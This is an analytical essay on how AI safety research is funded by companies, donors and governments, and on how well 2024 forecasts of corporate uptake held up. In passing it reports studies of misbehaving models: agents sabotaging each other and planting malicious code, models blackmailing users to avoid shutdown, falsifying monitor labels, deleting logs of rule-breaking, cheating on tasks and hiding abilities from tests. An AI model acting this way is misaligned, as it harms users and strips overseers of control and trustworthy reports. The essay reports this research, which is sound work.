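Secrecy can also make the corporate share of papers fall while corporate research grows. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues suggest it may have held some back for competitive reasons. If a company doubles its safety staff but publishes half as much, *S* rises when measured in people and falls when measured in papers.

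A newer count from 2026 comes closer to comparing companies with donors. A language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and classified 2,328 as AI safety research. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not including that year's NeurIPS. Interpretability was the largest area, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training, adversarial robustness and red teaming. These four areas made up 73% of the safety papers, while nine papers were about controlling untrustworthy AI systems.

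The compilers also checked who employed the authors and whom they thanked for funding. Google DeepMind researchers appeared on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Open Philanthropy was credited in 120, the Long-Term Future Fund in ten and the Future of Life Institute in eight. That is 232 mentions of the three companies and 138 of the three donors, or a corporate share of 63%. But a paper can have several mentions, and the share depends on whether a company must have led a paper for it to count, since Google DeepMind led only 42 of the 107 papers its researchers worked on.

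The compilers could check the full text of about 2,300 safety papers, and they confirmed a link to a safety organisation, AI company or funder on their list in only about 600. The proportion fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. These are minimum figures, because the search covered only the first page and part of the acknowledgements. Still, much of the field's growth seems to have come from researchers without support from the leading companies or the specialist donors. *S* leaves those researchers out, so it could be high even when much of an area's work has moved into ordinary academic research.

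### Counting people

Headcounts avoid the problem of unpublished papers, but they depend on which jobs are counted as safety work. According to one list posted online in 2025, the equivalent of about 620 full-time people worked on technical safety, up from an estimated 300 in 2022. Only 85 of the 620, or 14%, worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), however, estimates that more than 500 people at AI companies work on iterative alignment alone, which means repeatedly adjusting models to improve their output. Many of them belong to the teams that turn a newly trained model into a product. Replacing the 85 in the online list with 500 would raise the companies' share from 14% to 48%, but the 500 includes people whose product work also makes models behave better, while the 85 covers people who mainly do safety research.

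Arb Research also estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. Companies can therefore employ much of a field's workforce while using only a small share of their own staff.

Most of these numbers are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. It estimated that 10 to 50 people worked on unlearning, with funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the MacArthur Foundation, British and Canadian government institutes, and companies. We can't calculate *S* from such an entry without knowing how many people each funder supports. The compiler of the online list estimated staff numbers from organisations' websites. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that his centre had about 18 technical safety researchers, not the ten listed.

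For interpretability, the online list allows a rough calculation. It has 78 people at four companies, 27 at four research groups that rely mainly on donations, and 17 in two university groups. Without the universities, *S* is 74%. But the list puts each organisation in a single category. It counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers as interpretability researchers, although Anthropic has teams on other subjects. It counts none of Google DeepMind's 30, although DeepMind has an interpretability team. If Anthropic is also left out, the corporate share falls to 58%.

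### Goodfire's investors and interpretability grants

Money is even harder to compare, because investments and grants are different kinds of payment. Goodfire announced its $207 million in three rounds between August 2024 and February 2026. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million across 21 areas. Several of those areas were within interpretability, so interpretability would have received at most that much from this call alone, and $10 million is a more plausible guess.

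The corporate share depends on which of Goodfire's dollars count:

| What counts as corporate money | *C* | *S* if grants are $10 million | *S* if grants are $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three funding rounds | $207 million | 95% | 84% |
| The two rounds before February 2026 | $57 million | 85% | 59% |
| One year's pay for Goodfire's 29 listed staff, at an assumed $500,000 each | $14.5 million | 59% | 27% |

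Most of the money in the top row arrived in February 2026 and could not have paid for earlier research, so using that row would wrongly make donors look almost irrelevant. Goodfire may spend the money over several years, and some of it will go to sales and product development. The bottom row is closer to the cost of a year's work, although it leaves out computing and rests on a guess about pay. Researchers may also spend a grant over two years or more. A fair comparison would use what companies and grant recipients spent in the same year.

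Including other corporate and philanthropic spending would move the result in opposite directions. If half of the 40 safety researchers listed at Anthropic worked on interpretability and cost $500,000 each, they would add $10 million a year to *C*. Anthropic's spending on computing would add more, but outsiders don't know how much. On the philanthropic side, Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures have funded Transluce, and other foundations support smaller interpretability groups.

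Some funding is hard to classify as either philanthropic or corporate. Anthropic and the safety fund Juniper Ventures invested in Goodfire partly for reasons that donors share. Conversely, OpenAI co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba have given money to Transluce. Those gifts count as philanthropy even if the money came from selling AI.

*S* leaves out government funding. The US National Science Foundation's $9 million grant to Northeastern University was nearly as large as the $10 million guess for Open Philanthropy. In safety by design, governments may matter more than companies or donors. Delaney and colleagues found only two company papers there, but a British government agency had committed £59 million to a programme on AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Adding a third category for public money would keep such an area from looking neglected.

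### When product work becomes safety work

A company can change *S* without changing what anyone does. Suppose it has ten safety researchers and 100 people who improve its chatbot's answers, while donors support 40 researchers elsewhere, so *S* is 20%. If the company renames 40 of its product staff the alignment team, *C* rises to 50 and *S* to 56%. If it instead moves its ten safety researchers into product teams and stops calling them safety staff, *S* falls to zero. Arb Research notes that Meta describes safety as "integrated into" its capabilities research, which makes a separate headcount almost impossible.

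Published datasets also differ in what they count as safety research. Delaney and colleagues included only work relevant to large-scale accidents or misuse, and acknowledged no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. Strauss and colleagues used a broader definition of alignment that included making AI systems functional and helpful, which covers a lot of ordinary product development. A researcher who used the narrow definition for 2022 and the broad one for 2025 could find a surge in corporate safety work even if companies had done the same things in both years.

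Safety researchers disagree about the boundary too. The online post *PSA* responded to someone who had assumed that a large fraction of the safety community worked directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. *PSA* originally answered that almost nobody did, though it accepted that much other safety work had the same ultimate aim. In a related discussion, a researcher who also counted work on supervising, interpreting and red-teaming current models put the number at a few hundred people. Someone else objected that choosing instructions for a chatbot was not the same kind of work. A donor who sees only the total would not know which definition produced it.

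Companies also have a reason to prefer generous definitions, because a reputation for safety helps them attract customers and staff. The 2024 paper *Safetywashing* (Richard Ren et al.) uses its title word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. It proposes a way to detect this in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

One study combined many models' scores on tests of general ability, such as knowledge and reasoning, into one capability score per model. It weighted the tests using principal component analysis, which finds the single combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. It then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. If the two rankings are nearly the same, a company can improve its safety score just by building a more capable model.

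Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The choice of metric could also matter. For calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, one standard metric closely tracked capability and another hardly did.

This is a reason to be careful, when measuring *S*, with papers whose main evidence is a better score on such a benchmark. Their funders may have been paying for capability and would probably have done so without any interest in safety. But the correlation doesn't show that the research was useless for safety, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever caused the improvement. The test also applies only where a benchmark exists, so it provides little information about most of the money spent on understanding a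 model's internals.

### What a reliable dataset would need

Some of these faults are fairly easy to fix. Researchers could write down one definition of safety and apply it to every year, including those already counted. Two people could classify each project independently and publish how often they agreed. If a project fits several categories, researchers could divide its cost among them. They could also report separate totals for companies, donors and governments, so that readers could see whether a change in *S* came from growth on one side or decline on the other.

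A measure should count money in the year it was spent, not the year it was announced. That is possible for many grants, because charities publish accounts and researchers can report how they used the money. For companies, outsiders would need figures for staff time and computing costs by project, including projects that never led to a paper. They would also need evidence of why the company paid, since a safety team that saves the company money will probably survive a change of leadership, but one that a founder supports out of conviction may not. Companies could give these figures in confidence to an independent body, which would publish only the totals for each area.

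Even accurate annual funding totals would not show the order of events within a project. A company might take over research after a grant ends, a donor might withdraw because a company has started funding the research, or the two might fund different work throughout. Tracking who funded the same 50 projects, and when, over several years would help distinguish these cases.

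## Whether an area's commercial future can be predicted

A donor who wants to avoid paying for research that companies will soon fund has to forecast what companies will do. In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues made such forecasts for several areas of safety research, and enough has happened since to check most of the forecasts.

### What a forecast has to specify

A useful forecast names the area, a date and a level of spending, because a prediction as vague as "companies will take an interest in interpretability" is almost impossible to get wrong. The date and amount chosen can determine whether a forecast comes true. Suppose someone had predicted in September 2024 that the interpretability company Goodfire would raise at least $100 million in total by the end of 2025. The forecast would have failed, because Goodfire had raised $57 million by then. It would have succeeded with a deadline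 two months later, because the February 2026 round brought the total to $207 million. It would also have succeeded with a threshold of $50 million, which Goodfire passed in April 2025.

A forecaster should also give a probability. A common way to score it is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster with real knowledge should average less than that.

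Delaney and colleagues predicted how much research AI companies would do over "the next few years". They called their predictions tentative and gave no probabilities or spending levels. The amount of research is easier to observe than commercial uptake, but it doesn't prove uptake.

Their wording still allows a rough test. An area can count as active if at least two of the three companies they studied (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) published new research on it between October 2024 and late 2026.

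Delaney and colleagues based their forecasts on reputation, regulation and usefulness. They left out the values of founders and staff because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice between research areas, and because they thought companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew.

### Model organisms of misalignment

Safety researchers build language models with a known fault, such as a hidden goal, to test whether their methods can find or remove it. These models are called model organisms of misalignment, after the animals, such as mice, that biologists study when experiments on people would be too difficult or dangerous.

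Delaney and colleagues saw several reasons for companies to avoid deliberately building deceptive models for research. News of such a model might alarm the public, and the results might encourage regulation. A company that had demonstrated how its products could fail might also find it harder to fight a negligence claim. Simple, artificial models would teach it little about improving its products. But Delaney and colleagues noted that Anthropic's researchers had pioneered the approach and might continue anyway.

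Research on models built to misbehave did continue. Anthropic listed at least seven pieces of such work on its alignment research blog between March 2025 and March 2026. One was AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, which researchers can use to compare auditing methods. Delaney and colleagues had found one such paper from three companies in 31 months, equivalent to fewer than one in 13 months. However, some of Anthropic's seven repeat or extend the same experiments, so they represent fewer than seven separate projects.

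OpenAI's research is a better test, because the forecast had made an exception for Anthropic. In 2025 OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice about one narrow topic starts to behave maliciously on unrelated topics. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after this training. It identified several "misaligned persona" features, one of which, a toxic persona, could predict whether a model would misbehave. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. OpenAI later followed up with *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*.

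Companies could use these results more directly than the forecast assumed. OpenAI sold customers the ability to retrain its models on their own data, so a customer with bad data might have accidentally made a model malicious. Anthropic used model organisms to check its own procedures. In January 2026 it reported testing whether its pre-release audits could catch models it had trained to sabotage the company. A developer that relies on audits to decide whether to release a model has a reason to test those audits.

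The technique is still unreliable. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results from model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained the organisms.

The forecast that companies would do little research in this area was therefore wrong. It is harder to establish whether they do it for commercial reasons, because model organisms have no obvious market and Anthropic may be funding the work out of conviction.

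### Multi-agent safety

Multi-agent safety concerns harm that arises when AI systems interact, even if each would behave acceptably alone. For example, two pricing programs might learn to keep prices high. Delaney and colleagues expected the subject to become more relevant as companies developed autonomous agents, but they thought each developer might still have less reason to pay for prevention because it may be unclear whom to blame when systems from several developers cause an accident together. The developers might also have to test their systems together, which could raise concerns under competition law.

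Company research on multi-agent safety grew. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, argue that AI with general abilities might first appear as a network of specialised agents. They propose confining agents to controlled markets, with audits and records of each agent's reputation. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that teams of agents found more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents did.

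Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a wider set of experiments, including one in which researchers gave three copies of a model access to the same program and told each to translate it into a different programming language, without mentioning the others. The copies began to shut down one another's processes, lock one another out and plant disguised malicious code. The researchers ran 120 trials with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, but most trials with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were unresolved after four hours. The experiment was based on behaviour that Anthropic had seen in real use, and a customer running several agents on one program would soon notice such behaviour.

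The same research can also improve a product. Anthropic had 45 agents share a forum while they searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, and they found 266. Agents working separately found 21 while producing about a quarter as much text, but they searched only each project's core code, where the two methods were about equally efficient. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so a company that wanted to find as many as possible would use both.

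All the agents in these experiments ran on Anthropic's own models, so Anthropic was clearly responsible for fixing them. Every agent in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so responsibility was just as clear there.

Research on agents from different companies has followed the 2024 forecast more closely. In June 2026 Google DeepMind announced up to $10 million for this research, in grants of at most $1 million each (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). Its partners were the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences, the non-profit Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency, with support from Google's philanthropic arm. The organisers expect markets to deal with some of the problems and others to "fall through the gaps" (Cooperative AI Foundation, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*).

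Companies also did little multi-agent testing before release. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson found only two examples in the safety documents developers publish with new models. One was a basic set of capability tests for Claude Opus 5, and the other was a simulated business competition. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has an interest in showing the area needs money, but others can check his count against the published documents.

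Delaney and colleagues were therefore wrong about the amount of company research. Their point about blame may still explain why companies have studied their own agents while a joint fund supports research on how different companies' agents interact.

### Safety by design

Safety by design means building AI on principles that make its safety easier to establish, instead of training a neural network and then searching it for faults. One version aims for a mathematical proof that a system's risk stays below a set limit. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to avoid this research because it could take many years and its first products would probably be less capable than existing AI.

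Arb Research's 2025 review supports this. It lists ARIA, several non-profits and several academics as working on guaranteed-safe AI, but no leading AI company.

Investors have funded a related technology, though. Harmonic, a start-up whose AI writes mathematical proofs that ordinary software can check, raised $100 million in July 2025 and another $120 million that November. The same approach can prove that a computer program meets its specification. But proving this about a program that an AI wrote doesn't show that the AI will behave well on its next task.

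Whether Harmonic's money counts depends on how the area is defined. Arb Research includes AI that produces outputs with formal guarantees of safety, which could cover some verified software. Delaney and colleagues looked for alternatives to the way companies now build AI. Their forecast is probably right under their own definition, but it can't yet be settled because nobody has repeated their count of company papers.

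### Honesty, power-seeking and unlearning

Delaney and colleagues expected research on honesty to grow if early results were promising, because a model that makes fewer things up is more useful. In September 2025 OpenAI researchers argued that models guess partly because standard tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a model that is 20% sure of its answer can expect 0.2 points from guessing and none from admitting that it doesn't know. Two months later Anthropic published a comparison of lie detectors on models trained to be dishonest. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues described an OpenAI method that rewards beneficial traits in realistic situations, and reported that the improvements carried over to subjects outside the training.

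The honesty forecast was right, but the category covers both mistakes and deliberate deception. Companies have a clearer commercial reason to reduce mistakes, because customers often discover them but may not discover deception.

Delaney and colleagues expected more research on power-seeking if models became capable enough to gather resources or resist control, and began to do so. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's models for self-preservation and other faults. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, and adds four new kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and falsifying the labels used to monitor AI. Research on power-seeking did grow,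 as Delaney and colleagues forecast, but the amount of growth depends on how one classifies the papers, because not all of these failures involve seeking power.

Unlearning originally meant removing knowledge from a finished model. Companies have since worked on keeping dangerous knowledge out of models or controlling it from the start. In August 2025 Anthropic described experiments in removing harmful information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from training data. That December it described a way to confine dangerous knowledge to some of a model's parameters, where developers could easily delete it. By July 2026 its researchers were putting such knowledge into modules that a developer could switch on or off. A company could use these modules to sell vetted laboratories a model with more knowledge of virology than the public version.

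OpenAI also filtered some weapons-related material from the training data of gpt-oss, a pair of models it released for download in August 2025. Filtering is especially useful for such models, because people who download them can remove other safeguards. The forecast was right if unlearning includes work done before or during training.

Delaney and colleagues also expected more company research on controlling models that might be untrustworthy, and the companies have since published some.

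### How well the forecasts did

| Area | Company papers in the 2024 count | Forecast | What happened by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model organisms | 1 | Little added incentive | Several studies at Anthropic and OpenAI | Wrong |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Little added incentive | Studies at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and a joint fund | Wrong |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little added incentive | No known push by the three companies, but investment in machine-checked proofs | Undecidable |
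| Honesty | 3 | Some growth | Research on false statements and deception at Anthropic and OpenAI | Right |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Some growth | Tests of self-preservation and sabotage | Right |
| Unlearning | 2 | Some growth | Filtered training data and removable knowledge | Right on a broad definition |

A naive forecaster would have assumed that the 2024 distribution would persist, with model organisms at about 1% of company safety papers and honesty at about 4%. Testing those shares would require a new count by the same method. If the forecaster instead assumed that companies would produce about as many papers on each area as before, they were wrong about model organisms and multi-agent safety and missed the growth in the other three areas that can be scored. Delaney and colleagues got three forecasts right, compared with none for the naive forecaster.

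But someone who predicted that companies would do more research in every area would have been right about all five, because safety research as a whole was growing quickly. It was harder to identify the areas that companies would neglect. Delaney and colleagues named three and were wrong about two.

### What a forecaster could have known

The areas described so far suggest six possible predictors of commercial uptake. None of them fits every case.

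| Predictor | Cases it fits | Cases it misses | When a forecaster could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate usefulness | RLHF, honesty | Jailbreak defences, which can make a product slower or less helpful | After a working demonstration |
| Faults that customers notice | Red teaming, hijacked agents, reward hacking | Interpretability start-ups | Once the product was foreseeable |
| Clear blame | Chatbot errors, agents from one developer | Interpretability start-ups | Often in advance |
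| Legal duty | Evaluations | RLHF | Once lawmakers had published a proposal |
| Short time to payoff | RLHF after 2020 | Interpretability start-ups | Only roughly |
| Technical success | RLHF | Jailbreak robustness | After much of the research |

Customer complaints fit several of the clearest cases, but to use them for prediction, a forecaster has to imagine customers who don't exist yet. In 2016 nobody was selling AI agents that could do a day's work unattended, so reward hacking bothered engineers and not the public. A forecaster could not have known when such agents would arrive, but could have predicted that if companies ever sold them, they would pay to stop the agents from cheating. The forecast for power-seeking took this conditional form and held up well.

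Technical success is especially easy to judge in hindsight. RLHF looked cheap by 2017, yet Demis Hassabis still expected DeepMind's later chatbot project to fail. The argument that other researchers would already be working on RLHF if it were commercially important was also misleading. An area can also attract money without technical success. Jailbreak defences kept failing, which gave companies a reason to keep paying for new ones, and Goodfire raised its largest funding round after sparse autoencoders had done badly in several tests.

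Delaney and colleagues were more successful when they compared methods within one area by time to payoff. They expected companies to concentrate on RLHF and similar techniques because the returns were quicker and more likely than those from debate. That prediction has been correct so far. But RLHF took almost five years to go from the 2017 paper to OpenAI's default product, so someone who applied the same test in 2017 might have classed it as slow.

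A forecast based on law also depends on politics. Delaney and colleagues listed Joe Biden's executive order on AI as one reason for companies to work on evaluations, and Donald Trump revoked the order four months later.

They were less certain about interpretability, whose economic benefits they called indirect but possibly significant. Over the next 17 months, investors put $200 million into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. The forecast covered only research at the three AI companies, so this funding did not contradict it, but a donor who relied on the forecast would not have been looking for start-ups.

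Research may also become cheaper. Delaney and colleagues expected AI to do more safety research over time, and in August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had found fixes for all ten alignment failures in an experiment without making the models less capable. If automation cuts the cost of a project from $10 million to $2 million and the benefit stays at $100 million, a firm must capture 2% of the benefit to break even, down from 10%. Companies might then take up areas they had long ignored, and past cases would become a poorer guide to which areas turn commercial.

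### Selection bias and the missing failures

RLHF, red teaming, jailbreak robustness and interpretability attracted attention partly because companies started paying for them. Choosing cases by their outcome in this way creates selection bias, which can make a predictor look much better than it is.

Suppose 40 of 100 research areas promise an early product benefit, and ten of those become commercial. Of the other 60, two become commercial. A donor choosing what to fund needs to know how often promising areas become commercial, which here is ten in 40, or 25%. Someone who studies only the 12 areas that became commercial will instead find that ten of them, or 83%, had promised an early benefit. The promise of an early benefit is still a useful sign, since only about 3% of the other areas become commercial, but a donor who left every promising area to companies would be wrong about 30 of the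 40.

Areas with little known uptake help to correct this. Agent foundations tries to define mathematically what it means to be an agent, pursue a goal or optimise. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was one of its main supporters but moved away from it. In a statement quoted by Delaney and colleagues, the institute explained that it had grown "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to reveal what it has learned even when its answers differ from that knowledge. Paul Christiano and two colleagues set out the problem in 2021, and Delaney and colleagues thought much of the work was too theoretical to attract most companies. Debate dates from 2018. Arb Research lists researchers from Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute among those working on it, but debate has not become a standard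 technique in products, as RLHF has.

None of the three offered a quick payoff, which makes time to payoff look like a useful predictor. But companies may take the useful part of an idea and give it another name. Constitutional AI, for example, resembles part of Christiano's early plan for supervising advanced systems, and Anthropic's work on lie detection has much in common with eliciting latent knowledge. If every part that works is counted under another category, the original area will always look uncommercial, even when companies use its ideas.

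Some of these areas may just need more time. Researchers described adversarial examples in 2013, and the large security companies began buying AI testing firms 11 years later. Debate was only eight years old in 2026, so its lack of a market is weak evidence that it will never have one.

There are only 15 cases: the original four areas, evaluations, reward hacking, the six areas in the table of forecasts, and the three with little uptake. Some of them overlap, since Delaney and colleagues treated agent foundations as part of safety by design, debate as part of human feedback, and eliciting latent knowledge as part of honesty.

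With so few cases, a worthless predictor can easily look good. A coin toss for each of 15 areas would match at least 11 of the outcomes about 6% of the time. With six such predictors, the chance that at least one would do that well is about 31%. The outcomes are also not independent, because the release of ChatGPT increased demand in several areas at once and the same few companies made many of the decisions.

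## What remains underfunded inside an area after companies enter it

When companies began paying for jailbreak defences, they mostly chose ones that protected their own products and customers. Residual work is the research in an area that companies still do not fund after they enter it. A donor who leaves as soon as companies enter would stop supporting this residual work too. However, residual work is not always short of money, because other donors and governments may already fund it.

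### Which faults a donor left to companies

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, typically in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Several of its 21 research areas were in fields that companies already funded, including jailbreaks and interpretability. Its conditions therefore suggest what the foundation thought companies would leave undone.

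For jailbreaks, Open Philanthropy (2025) wanted only "competent violations", in which a model effectively pursues a goal that its developer tried to forbid. It excluded cases where a model makes something up, misunderstands a request or gets derailed while trying to do something harmless. It expected those failures to disappear as developers made their models more capable.

Open Philanthropy looked for behaviour that kept serving the same goal over several steps or in altered situations. One example is an agent that deletes the log of its own rule-breaking, then finds the log and deletes it again after a tester moves it. A better model might do this more reliably, whereas it would probably avoid a mistake such as deleting the only backup while clearing disk space because the file looked like a duplicate. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of failure.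 It also recommended Daniel Ziegler's advice, from Redwood's injury-classifier project, to choose tasks in which only a competent system could cause a catastrophe.

The foundation was betting on which problems greater capability alone would fix. The bet looks sound for deleted backups, which customers notice and complain about. It also looks sound for deliberate cheating, which capability alone doesn't seem to fix. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any earlier public model it had tested in the same way. But mistakes can take years to disappear, and an error-prone agent can do serious damage in the meantime.

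Open Philanthropy applied an explicit commercial test in only one area, research on making models do more of their reasoning in writing. A reasoning model does some of its work in the text it writes before answering and some in hidden calculations between words. The foundation wanted models that were very weak without written reasoning and much stronger with it, so that a monitor could read most of what they were doing. Companies already profit from long written reasoning because it improves answers, so the foundation would fund only proposals that went further in this direction than companies already had reason to go. A model built this way might cost more to run than an ordinary one and answer no better, so few customers would want it.

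Lists of neglected work can go out of date quickly. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy knew of no realistic case in which probes on a model's activations had proved useful for oversight. About a year later, Anthropic described a jailbreak defence that used such a probe to screen every exchange. An older appeal to donors, *The case for independent AI safety funding*, lists adversarial robustness and alignment theory among the subjects that AI companies largely neglect. That is no longer true of adversarial robustness, but it remains closer to the truth for alignment theory.

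### Errors that labellers miss

The main gap in RLHF concerns answers that people cannot judge. Open Philanthropy cited a finding by Saunders and co-authors that human raters missed many errors in model-written text, some of them critical. It also cited preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning can teach models to exploit the kinds of errors raters miss. It asked for experiments in which the people themselves were wrong, not just experiments in which a model fooled a learned reward model.

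The Bradley-Terry formula shows why the distinction is important. If 70% of labellers prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one, the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher by

log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

Collecting ten times as many labels only makes the estimate of 0.85 more precise. A company can buy more comparisons to fix a reward model that disagrees with its labellers, but it needs a different method when the labellers are mistaken. Its customers may not push for one, because they are likely to miss the same errors.

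### Downloaded models and very rare failures

Classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs offer no protection once people run the model on their own computers. Open Philanthropy ruled out this kind of defence in one of its favourite research areas and asked for ways to make the model itself reliable, because monitors have faults too and attackers or the model might learn to evade them. A defence inside the model would stay with it after a download, although a determined user could retrain the model to remove it.

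Unlearning may remain underfunded. Open Philanthropy specified a strict test for it. Suppose a developer tries to remove 100 facts from a model, and an attacker with full access to the model retrains it on 80 of those facts. If the model can then answer questions about the other 20, the knowledge was still there. Open Philanthropy reported that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove information. Companies have since experimented with keeping dangerous material out of the training data, which could reduce the need for unlearning.

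Rare catastrophic failures are hard to find by testing any model, downloaded or not. Because *n* clean tests rule out only failure rates above about 3/*n*, ruling out a failure that happens once in ten million requests takes about 30 million tests. A method called importance sampling needs far fewer. The tester concentrates on requests likely to cause the failure, then corrects for how rare those requests are. Suppose a certain phrase appears in one request in a million, and a tenth of the requests that contain it get dangerous instructions. A tester who tries 1,000 requests with the phrase will see about 100 failures and can estimate the overall rate as

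0.1 × 0.000001 = 0.0000001,

or one in ten million. This works only if the tester thinks of the phrase. Open Philanthropy was therefore interested in predicting unseen failures from the statistics of a model's internal activations, although it noted that importance sampling had done better in a comparison by Wu and Hilton. A company has less reason to pay for such research than for ordinary testing, since a user who wanted the dangerous instructions will not report the fault.

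### What testers depend on

Commercial red teaming leaves out tests by people the developer does not pay. Suppose a testing firm has a contract worth $2 million a year, and a damning report would lower the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. Publishing it would cost the firm an expected $600,000 in next year's revenue. Even an honest firm might describe the faults more gently or agree to test something less embarrassing.

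A tester funded by donors can still lose access to the model. METR, for example, refuses company money but depends on companies for access.

Independent testing does receive some funding. METR has raised about $71 million in commitments. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, secured more than $30 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are among its main supporters. FAR.AI also makes grants, using $12 million from Open Philanthropy. One of these, listed in *FAR.AI Grant Program*, supports an automated red-teaming system at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

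AI companies also support outside research through shared funds. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports more than $5 million for 11 organisations, including FAR.AI, Apollo Research and the British company Faculty, which is automating red teaming for biological risks. A shared fund makes testers less dependent on any one developer, but they still depend on the industry. *The case for independent AI safety funding* argues that companies prefer solutions that help them financially, and that outside researchers may find it easier to say when a company is acting irresponsibly. The argument is plausible, though it comes from a fund that was asking for donations.

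Donors can have conflicts of interest too. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for the foundation's executive director. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, presumably because employees who own shares in a company have a stake in what its evaluators find.

In interpretability, the corresponding gap is auditing that does not depend on the developer. Researchers can study open models without permission, and the Northeastern University project helps academics do so. But only the developer of a closed commercial model can let them inspect its internals. Even Transluce, which takes no payment from OpenAI, depends on OpenAI for access, so funding alone would not close this gap.

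Open Philanthropy also listed practical uses of interpretability among its favourite topics, and some of these would interest companies. It wanted methods for bringing out a model's full abilities, so that the model could not hide them in a safety test, and acknowledged that strong versions of these methods could also make models perform better. A donor who funds such research may therefore be subsidising product development.

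### A billion dollars and too few people to spend it

Donors have responded to faster AI progress by giving much more, though not all of the money is for research. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and training people for the field. The foundation expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

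The biggest grant, $160 million approved by Coefficient Giving, is for Resolution, a new organisation whose staff might work on problems that companies leave behind. The grant is four times the planned budget of the whole 2025 call. Geoffrey Irving leads Resolution, which aims to expand rigorous alignment research. He had started OpenAI's larger team for applying RLHF to language models and later became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years, nearly three times the total Open Philanthropy had recommended for it by the end of its injury-classifier period. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years.

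Theory has also gained support. In 2025 Open Philanthropy set a high bar for funding conceptual research and entirely new approaches to aligning systems far more capable than people. It thought this work had more intellectual appeal than results, or had made little clear progress, and it doubted that it could recognise useful proposals. Areas that don't attract companies can therefore struggle to persuade donors too. But in 2026, 12 days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the foundation approved an initial $10 million for him to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

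Governments also fund alignment research. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched an international fund of more than £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The fund later awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. The institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them. The research areas range from theory to experiments.

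Companies helped pay for that work. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the supporters, alongside charities and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia. A project that no company would fund alone may therefore get some company money through a coalition. The support may not be steady, however. The institute expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

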